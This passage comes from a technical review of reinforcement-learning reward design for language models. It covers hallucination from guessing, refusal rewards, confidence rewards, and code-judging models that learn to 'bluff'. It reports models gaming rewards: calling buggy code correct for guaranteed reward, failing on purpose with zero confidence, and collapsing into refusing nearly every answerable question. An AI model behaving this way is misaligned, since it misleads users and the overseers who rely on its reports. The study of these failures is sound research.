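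Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the tests that developers use to compare and select models, but outcome RL can build the same incentive to guess into training. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four say "I don't know", three give false answers and one guesses correctly. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other seven rollouts −0.125. The four guesses have a combined advantage of +0.5 and the four refusals have −0.5, so training favours guessing even though three of the four guesses were false. If all four guesses had been false, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group about avoiding false answers.

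### What guessing does not explain

This account closely fits the hallucination tax, because the same models declined less often after training that never rewarded declining. It also fits the model that invented tools after training on tasks that always required a tool. For o3, it fits the pattern of more correct answers, more false answers and fewer refusals, but OpenAI has not confirmed the cause. The account also doesn't explain why o1, which was also trained with large-scale RL, still declined 37% of the PersonQA questions, since an incentive to guess predicts that a model will decline less often but not how much less.

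Guessing can't explain why the RL-only model's TriviaQA accuracy fell from 45.4% to 15.5%, because guessing cannot lower accuracy. Repetition, poor formatting or damage to the model's recall could all have contributed. Guessing also can't explain R1's lower score on HaluEval-QA, where the task is to choose between two given answers.

Reasoning does remove some false statements. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered either two or three. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The question contained the information needed, so more careful work could fix the error, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the model never learned.

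Search can help in such cases, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. But a scoring rule that gives nothing for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer.

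### GPT-5-mini and later models

OpenAI's later small model GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini because it declines to answer more often, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, but its accuracy is still slightly higher. The ranking reverses when the instructions state how the test scores errors and refusals. The researchers do not say which part of GPT-5-mini's training made it decline more often.

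They also tested four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. In the instructions, they gave the confidence threshold above which answering had a higher expected score than declining. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, so they could adjust their behaviour to the stakes.

They did not adjust enough. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at that penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. With a nine-point penalty the scores were again negative, so fewer than 90% were correct. The test used each model's default settings, and the researchers caution against treating it as a controlled comparison of the four.

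A simple check reduced errors in all four models without further training. The model answered each question twice and declined if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This also reduced accuracy, so a developer who followed an ordinary leaderboard would have had a reason to leave the check out. When the instructions explained the scoring, the check improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. It helped even with no penalty, because the model then used the two attempts to pick the better answer instead of declining.

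The website Live in the Future gives second-hand results for 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate appears to be the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, as in the last column of the PersonQA table. GPT-5.5's rate cannot be a share of all questions, because the model also answered 57% of them correctly.

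On that reading, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of all questions and declined only about 6%. On PersonQA, false answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly were 30% for o1 and 80% for o3. The tests are too different to show whether models improved between 2025 and 2026. The range from 36% to 86% does suggest that advanced models still differ greatly in how readily they guess, but we can't tell from results for finished products how much of that difference comes from RL.

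## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Developers can counter the incentive to guess by giving refusals their own reward. The reward is simple to calculate, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026, models often refused far more or far less than the calculation implies.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer pays 1, a wrong one costs c, and a refusal pays r. A model with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering. Answering is better than refusing only when

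p > (r + c)/(1 + c).

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a refusal earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 30%. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a refusal earns 0, and a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 75%.

A refusal reward of 0.75 with no penalty for errors also gives a threshold of 75%. The two schemes are equivalent under the original GRPO, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves its advantages unchanged.

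*TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being correct. The model kept refusing some questions when trained with this reward, but its refusals quickly fell to nearly zero when it was trained with a reward that only scored answers as right or wrong.

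The rule describes a model that has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right and has already learned the best policy. A model in training may meet neither condition.

### A search agent that refused everything

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) compared several ways of teaching an agent to refuse to answer. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched Wikipedia for up to 20 turns to answer questions that require combining several facts, and could instead reply "not enough information". The results below are averages over three benchmarks.

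The agent learned by imitating a stronger model's searches, but adding more refusals to the examples barely changed how often it refused. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples, it refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, respectively.

The effect of adding unanswerable questions to RL depended on how the agent had been trained beforehand. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained with RL from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, while one that had first imitated successful searches refused 1.8%.

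Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed reward for refusing, with no penalty for wrong answers. In the table, wrong answers are all responses that were neither correct nor refusals.

| Training | Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| RL from scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Imitation, then RL | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
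| Imitation, then RL | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Imitation, then RL | 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Imitation, then RL | 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing should make refusing worthwhile only when the agent has less than a 5% chance of being right. But the agent trained from scratch refused almost every question.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal", since refusing is much easier than carrying out a search over several steps. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain how GRPO makes the problem worse. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. In such a group, refusals get a positive advantage whenever they earn a higher reward than wrong answers, however small the difference.

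Suppose two of eight rollouts refuse and earn 0.05, while the other six are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.022. After normalization, each refusal has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the two refusals were replaced by correct answers earning 1 each. Zhang and colleagues normalized their rewards this way, so making the refusal reward smaller did not weaken its effect in groups containing only refusals and wrong answers.

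As refusals become more common, the agent searches less and has fewer chances to find a correct answer. Once every rollout ends in a refusal, training has no signal left to undo the collapse. An agent that has already learned to search is less likely to collapse, because more of its groups contain a correct answer, which raises the group's average reward above the reward for refusing.

Even after imitation, the agent did not follow the rule closely. With a refusal reward of 0.8, it should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right, but 74.7% of its answers were correct. Part of the mismatch may come from a separate reward for citing supporting documents, which the rule does not include.

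### A different refusal reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, adjusts the refusal reward to the difficulty of the question. They first measure how often an agent trained without refusals answers each training question correctly. If that share is p, a refusal pays

1 − p^γ.

The "courage" factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values reduce the reward for refusing. At γ = 0.2, the reward for refusing is 0.13 on a question that the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 when the success rate is 5%, the lowest rate the formula uses. At this setting, answering and refusing have the same expected reward when the success rate is about 25%, compared with 50% at γ = 1.

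To guard against collapse, the method also compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share that the formula implies, which is the average of 1 − p^γ. If the agent refuses more often than that, the reward for refusing falls, reaching −1 if the agent refuses everything. If it refuses less often, the reward rises towards 1.

For example, suppose the expected share is 20% but the agent refuses 60% of the time. On the question with a 50% success rate, the refusal reward drops from 0.13 to −0.44. A refusal now gets a lower reward than a wrong answer, so even groups with no correct answer train the agent to return to searching.

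After imitation, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 lowered wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. The fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers (27.3%) but fewer correct ones (48.8%). AWA-RL also worked from scratch. Wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 29.5%, and correct ones fell from 49.3% to 45.9%.

The adaptive reward's advantage over a fixed reward shrinks when the agent refuses more. With γ = 0.5, the agent gave 48.4% correct and 21.0% wrong answers, close to the 46.9% and 19.3% under a fixed reward of 0.4. The adaptive reward's clearest benefit is that it prevented the collapse in training from scratch.

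Developers still have to find γ by trial, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best value depends on the questions and the starting model. The trials can be short, because the refusal rate settled within the first 20 to 30 of the 90 training steps. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

### The same reward, very different refusal rates

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested the decision rule more directly by varying only the refusal reward. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on questions from medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers plus "I don't know". A correct answer paid 1 and a wrong one −1, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. The last two columns give the shares of correct, wrong and refused questions:

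| Refusal reward | Threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

The first row matches the rule. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so refusing never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model refused. Both models refused more often as the reward for refusing rose.

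The size of the effect was much harder to predict. At a reward of 0, Granite refused 78% of the questions and Qwen refused 16%. Granite could answer fewer of the questions correctly, which justifies some of the difference, but it also refused too much. About 71% of the answers it gave at a reward of 0 were correct, so those questions should still have been worth answering at a threshold of 65%, but Granite refused all of them at that threshold.

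Qwen's improvement also came with a large loss of correct answers. Before training, when it was allowed to say "I don't know", it answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. Training with the reward of 0.3 cut both figures by about 17 points, so the model lost roughly one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely damaging accuracy, which is a generous interpretation of this result. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

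The starting point mattered as much as the reward. In another version, Granite first learned by imitation to say "I don't know" on the medical questions it had got wrong. After RL with a refusal reward of 0, it refused 7% of the questions instead of 78%. On open-ended mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, and RL alone left the rate at zero. GRPO cannot reinforce a refusal that never appears in the rollouts.

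First teaching the model to refuse solved that problem but also reduced correct answers. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the answers in an imitation stage with "I don't know", then used RL. Wrong answers in mathematics fell from 54.0% to 26.0%, and correct ones from 46.0% to 35.0%.

### KnowRL and an attempt to reproduce it

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being correct is above two-thirds. It also gives a bonus of up to 1, based on the share of factual claims in the model's reasoning that an external knowledge source supports.

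They trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals doubled from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions. For Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, wrong answers fell from 76.3% to 60.3%, and the number of correct answers fell from seven to six.

The models lost almost no correct answers in training because they had given almost none before it. Their accuracy on the questions they still answered also remained far below 67%, the level above which answering earns more reward than refusing on average. After training, the DeepSeek model still answered 59% of the questions and got fewer than 3% of those right.

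Most of the reduction came from the reward for the final answer. Without the factual check on the reasoning, the same model's wrong answers still fell to 60.7%, and adding the check lowered them by only three more points. When Ren and colleagues penalized refusals as heavily as wrong answers, refusals rose at first but later fell, and the model ended with 78.7% wrong answers.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated the KnowRL training, using the same reward in every run. In one run, which began with an imitation stage, the model refused 0.2% of the time in the final fifth of training. Every run that used the published learning rate or left out the imitation stage collapsed into refusals.

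Amatya and colleagues also applied KnowRL to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training barely changed the model's results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with correct answers going from 3.4% to 3.2% and refusals from 81.2% to 82.2%. A related method, FAITH, also rewards appropriate refusals, but the model they trained with it answered every question. Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original papers and did only one training run per method, so a full-scale run might do better. Their results still show that a developer cannot predict the refusal rate from the reward alone.

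A higher refusal reward usually produces more refusals, but the refusal rate also depends on the model, its earlier training, the learning rate and sometimes the batch size. When Gao and colleagues used TruthRL's reward with batches of 64, the model soon refused every question. Developers therefore have to find a suitable setting by trial and error, and repeat the search when they change the model.

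### How many correct answers refusals cost

*KARL*, from April 2026, uses the group of rollouts to judge whether the model can answer a question. If at least one rollout is correct, correct answers earn 1, while refusals and wrong answers earn −1. If none is correct, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

The judgement depends on the size of the group. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct answer, and in those groups training favours refusal. To avoid an early collapse, Gao and colleagues first use a right-or-wrong reward on half of the questions, then switch to the new reward for all of them.

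They trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on held-out questions from the same set:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues stress that KARL lowered wrong answers by 38.6 points and raised correct ones by 4.0 compared with the untrained model. Compared with ordinary RL, KARL lowered wrong answers by 27.0 points but also lowered correct ones by 13.6. Some of the loss in correct answers is unavoidable, because a model that always answers will sometimes guess correctly.

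For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KARL reduced wrong answers from 63.0% under ordinary RL to 24.2%, but it also reduced correct answers from 37.0% to 26.3%. TruthRL's reward reduced both further, to 5.1% wrong and 11.9% correct.

Llama's final refusal rate varied irregularly with the share of first-stage questions under the right-or-wrong reward. The rate was 50.0% when the share was 0%, 35.5% at 25%, 40.6% at 50% and 47.0% at 75%. At 100%, it was zero, because the model had stopped refusing before the second stage could reward refusals.

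*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, also from April 2026) addresses a different problem by training a model to recognize questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a mathematics problem with a missing condition. About 30% of the RL questions are of this kind, taken from the set that Song and colleagues built to measure the hallucination tax.

On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. On an unanswerable question, a refusal earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. Suppose the model is unsure whether a question is answerable, but would solve it half the time if it is. Refusing then has the higher expected reward only if the model is more than 60% sure that the question is unanswerable, assuming it can explain why. If it can't, it has to be more than 83% sure.

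This reward never favours admitting ignorance on a question that has an answer, because even a wrong guess earns more than a refusal. It teaches the model to spot faulty questions, which is different from recognising what it does not know.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first by imitation and then with GRPO. The share of unanswerable questions that the model answered fell from 90.6% to 31.9%. On answerable questions, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and mistaken refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

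Again, the comparison with the untrained model hides a loss of accuracy. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, the model answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly and mistakenly refused only 0.5%, but it tried to answer 95.6% of the unanswerable ones. Learning to refuse therefore lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about ten points.

### Refusals on unfamiliar questions

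KARL gives the best evidence that learned refusals carry over to new subjects. Gao and colleagues trained only on NaturalQuestions, then tested both models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The table compares each model before and after training:

| Test | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong | Qwen, correct | Qwen, wrong |
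|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.6% → 67.9% | 27.1% → 8.6% | 49.7% → 51.7% | 33.3% → 17.4% |
| BioASQ | 55.8% → 57.7% | 43.9% → 9.5% | 43.2% → 43.0% | 35.0% → 21.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% → 80.0% | 18.0% → 10.9% | 88.0% → 87.2% | 11.1% → 10.5% |

On TriviaQA and BioASQ, both models gave far fewer wrong answers, with little or no drop in correct ones. The effect was smaller on the multiple-choice test, and for Qwen it was negligible. The new format may have made the model less likely to refuse, or the model may have had less reason to refuse because it already answered 88% of those questions correctly.

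Abstain-R1's improvement carried over less well to new benchmarks. On its own test, which draws on the same sources as its imitation data, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark it had not seen in training, they rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%. They also rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware, but Liang and colleagues report results only for unanswerable questions there, so it is unclear whether the model also refused more answerable ones.

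### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to answer every question and state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

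If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when it states a confidence of q = p. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20. A model that states q = p earns p² on average, so it still gains by finding the answer most likely to be correct.

A logarithmic penalty also makes honest confidence the best choice for a given answer, but it has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can then avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the natural-logarithm penalty, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success receives about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate failure with zero confidence receives 0. Deliberate failure has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

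*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirmed the problem on a toy task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its confidence was perfectly accurate but it got nothing right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.02.

Stated confidence would let developers choose the trade-off after training. A harness could apply the decision rule itself, showing only answers with at least 75% confidence in one product and 30% in another. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate on the questions users ask. The toy task cannot show that this holds for new topics, and the formula does not guarantee it, because training compares confidence with results only on the training questions. Before relying on a 75% threshold for medical questions, a developer would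 need to check that about three-quarters of the medical answers given with 75% confidence are correct.

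## When training teaches a model to call buggy code correct

When a developer rewards "I don't know", the model can earn reward with an answer that nobody has to check, and some models trained this way end up refusing everything. A model that reviews code can collapse in a similar way, but its unchecked answer is "this program is correct", which may be false. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether programs are correct and found that one comparison, which a developer can make before RL begins, usually predicts whether a model will keep reporting bugs or end up calling nearly every program correct.

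### A verdict that tests cannot confirm

The programs are short Python functions from MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems. Half are correct. Each of the others has one changed detail, such as a constant or a comparison, that makes it fail a test. The model answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A checker runs that input through the suspect function and a correct version. It accepts the counterexample if the suspect function returns a different result, crashes or times out.

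One problem asks for the nth term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and common difference d. The correct function returns a + (n − 1)d, and the altered one returns a + (n − 2)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, they return 9 and 7, so this input exposes the bug. An input with d = 0 would not expose it, because both functions would return a.

The model earns r for a valid counterexample and nothing for an invalid one. It always earns b for answering "correct", even when the program is buggy. On the altered function, it can therefore guarantee itself b by calling the code correct, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff. If it reports the bug instead, it earns r only if its counterexample works. Before RL, the study's 3-billion-parameter coding model bluffed on this function when it gave its most likely answer, but three of its eight random samples contained a valid counterexample.

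The researchers deliberately did not run tests before rewarding the answer "correct". Tests can miss bugs, so a model trained with them could still be rewarded for calling a buggy program correct. Every buggy program in the experiment represents one whose bugs the tests missed. This makes the average reward for bluffing higher than it would usually be. If tests caught 80% of the bugs, a bluff would receive only 0.2b on average.

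### The payoff threshold

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. On a buggy program, a bug report earns p·r on average and a bluff earns b. If k of the n rollouts in a GRPO group bluff and the rest report a bug, the expected advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − p·r)

bug report: k/n × (p·r − b).

The number of bluffs changes the size of these advantages but not their signs. Training should therefore favour bug reports when

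p·r/b > 1.

The coding model had a p of 0.735, so the break-even value of r/b was 1/0.735, or 1.36. The model should keep reporting bugs if r is 1.5 times b, which makes p·r/b 1.10, but learn to bluff if r is 1.2 times b, which makes it 0.88. With b = 0.3 and four bluffs among eight rollouts, the average advantage of a bug report is about +0.015 when r is 0.45 and about −0.018 when r is 0.36, so this reduction in r is enough to reverse the direction of training.

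These two payoffs are worked examples. In the actual runs, the coding model collapsed at 0.80 and 0.95, so it would very probably collapse at 0.88 too. The outcome at 1.10 is less certain, because the next run above it, at 1.25, was still recovering from a near-total collapse when training ended.

The comparison has the same form as the rule for rewarding refusals, except that the dishonest answer earns the guaranteed reward. It is easier to apply because a developer can measure p by sampling counterexamples and running the checker on them.

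### Seven tests of the rule

Most of the evidence comes from logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules. The model must decide whether a goal follows from the facts. To show that it does not, the model must list everything that does follow, and a checker verifies the list. Claiming that the goal follows earns b even without a valid proof, so this answer corresponds to "correct" for code. The puzzles are useful because the researchers can generate as many as they need and check every answer exactly.

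The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles with proofs two or three levels deep. They also tested a "sharpened" version at each depth, which had a higher p because it was first rewarded only for valid proofs and lists. The remaining conditions were two code models and a model that could say "I don't know" on school mathematics.

Honesty here means the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, or of false goals that it calls false. A run survived if honesty was at least 60% at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20%. (On school mathematics, collapse means refusing nearly everything.) The table shows the closest values of p·r/b at which every run collapsed or every run survived:

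| Condition | p before RL | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, 3-billion-parameter coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics with refusals | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

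Six conditions have both ends of the range. Four of these ranges contain 1, and two lie just below it. This support is limited because three of those four ranges are wide and most endpoints come from a single run each. The better evidence is that none of the runs above 1, including 18 logic runs, ended in collapse.

Sharpening also allows a test within one model. At a payoff ratio r/b of 1.39, the depth-3 model had a p·r/b of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs, while its sharpened version had a p·r/b of 1.07 and survived in all three. The two versions started out about equally honest, but the sharpened one had also learned to recognize true goals more consistently, so the higher p may not explain the whole difference.

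In the school mathematics runs, whether the model refused a problem depended little on the problem itself. When the penalty for wrong answers was four times the calculated threshold, the model refused at least 99% of the held-out problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before RL.

### Recovering from just below the threshold

The rule treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. The checker rewards only valid counterexamples, so the model gets better at producing them. If p rises far enough while the model still reports some bugs, reporting a bug earns more reward than calling the code correct, and the model returns to reporting bugs honestly.

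This happened on the depth-2 puzzles at p·r/b = 0.95. In four runs, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then climbed back to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Over the same period, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised p·r/b from 0.95 to about 1.06.

To test whether the improvement in p was responsible, Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the runs with a lottery in place of the checker. The lottery gave a reward of r with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the answer was valid. The average reward was therefore the same at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five checker runs survived and two ended between survival and collapse.

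A model that stops reporting bugs altogether cannot recover this way, because GRPO gets no signal from a group made up entirely of bluffs. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. With a reward for a safe fallback, they found that standard methods could learn something useful when that reward was lower than the model's success rate, which agrees with the threshold.

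Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the recovery process. Before training the depth-3 model at 0.92, they recorded the simulation's forecast that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. They also predicted that the runs with the checker would stay more honest than the lottery runs. These predictions held in three runs of each kind, which ended at 20% to 47% honesty with the checker and at most 0.2% with the lottery.

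The first part of the forecast is a weak test, because the simple threshold also implies failure below 1. The simulation predicted the course of the runs less accurately. By step 40, honesty with the checker had dropped to between 4% and 15%, below one version's likely range of 23% to 46% and mostly below the other's range of 9% to 29%.

### The early dip

Runs just above the threshold often get worse before they improve, because half of the training programs are correct. On those programs, answering "correct" earns b and answering "buggy" earns nothing. Training therefore makes the model more likely to answer "correct", even on buggy programs, because the model does not adjust its verdicts on the two kinds separately.

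Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to the rule. A training step raises honesty only when

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ.

Here κ (kappa) is the push from correct programs relative to the push from buggy ones, and p̃ is a version of p that gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. A program adds to either push only while its rollouts include both verdicts. As the model labels correct programs "correct" more consistently, κ shrinks and the threshold falls back towards 1.

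For the 3-billion-parameter coder, κ measured from the model's gradients was about 0.92 before RL. Using the ordinary p, the model's honesty should rise from the first step only if p·r/b is above about 2.1. With p·r/b at 1.25, the model called 66% of buggy programs buggy before RL, 26% at step 10 and at most 1% from step 20 to step 60, then recovered to 39% by step 100. With p·r/b at 0.95, the rate fell to 0% by step 20 and never recovered. A developer who looked only at honesty during the first 60 steps could not have told which run would recover.

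In another run at 1.25, the researchers removed the correct programs from training, and the dip disappeared. After ten steps, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this in larger models that were trained to repair code using only buggy programs. They asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. Ordinary GRPO lowered the share that the models left unchanged, from 30.6% to 19.3% at 4 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 26.9% at 27 billion.

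### When reporting bugs pays too much

Raising r relative to b makes bug reports more attractive, but this push also carries over, in the other direction. Above a certain payoff, it outweighs what the model learns from correct programs, and the model starts calling them buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this ceiling at a p·r/b of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. The last column of the table gives the overall share of wrong verdicts, calculated from the other two because the test had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs:

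| Model and p·r/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before RL | 66% | 80% | 27% |
| Coder, 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Coder, 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 32% |
| Coder, 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 24% |
| Coder, 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 31% |
| Phi, before RL | 65% | 74% | 31% |
| Phi, 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 49% |
| Phi, 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 29% |
| Phi, 2.00 | 66% | 78% | 28% |
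| Phi, 3.00 | 87% | 52% | 31% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught far more bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. Even at 2, the best ratio tested, wrong verdicts fell by only about three percentage points from before RL. Changing the payoff mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Each row after training comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvement was limited in both models.

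Both errors can fall when the reward also checks the verdict "correct". In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge competition programs. They rewarded an "accepted" verdict only when the program had passed the contest's official tests. For a faulty program, 75% of the full reward depended on finding an input that broke it. The share of faulty programs for which the model found such an input rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. When they added a penalty for accepting faulty programs, the model's "accepted" verdicts on hard problems became slightly more reliable, with 81.0% of them right instead of 77.8%. But the model accepted only 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%.

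A developer who measures only how often a model finds bugs would miss this kind of damage. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics. Two reward designs produced models equally good at finding counterexamples to false statements, but one model recognized true theorems 31 percentage points more often than the other.

### Paying generously first

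If a higher p allows a lower payoff, a developer can train with a high payoff until p has risen and then lower the payoff. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest lowering it once the new payoff ratio times the model's current p is above 1.

Training on the depth-2 puzzles began with 100 steps at a p·r/b of 3, which raised p from 0.77 to 0.87. The payoff was then cut to a level that would have given a p·r/b of 0.95 at the original p. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps, whereas all four runs trained at that payoff from the start had shown a deep drop.

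On the depth-3 puzzles, the sharpening served as the generous phase and had raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the payoff cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended between 78% and 82%. Runs that used the lower payoff from the start ended between 20% and 47%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the schedule, because the sharpened model had trained for 200 more steps and the other runs had not clearly stopped changing.

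Lowering the reward would be most useful for code, where a high reward makes the model report bugs that don't exist. The researchers tested the schedule only on the puzzles, which never reached their ceiling, so it is unknown whether a code model would stop making false reports and stay honest after the reward was lowered.

### A collapsed model still separates true from false

A model that calls every goal true may have lost the ability to distinguish true goals from false ones, or it may still distinguish them internally but no longer report the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They fitted it to the depth-2 model before RL, when it was 99% accurate, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

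Given one true goal and one false goal at random, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the false goals' scores had moved closer to those of the true goals. The probe, with its original cut-off, labelled 55% to 98% of the false goals as true, much as the collapsed models did.

RL had therefore shifted the internal signal without erasing the difference between true and false goals. This supports calling the behavior a "bluff", because the model still had the information needed for the right answer. It does not show that the model used that information when it answered, or that it had anything like an intention to deceive. The evidence also comes only from the logic puzzles.

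### A threshold instead of a curve

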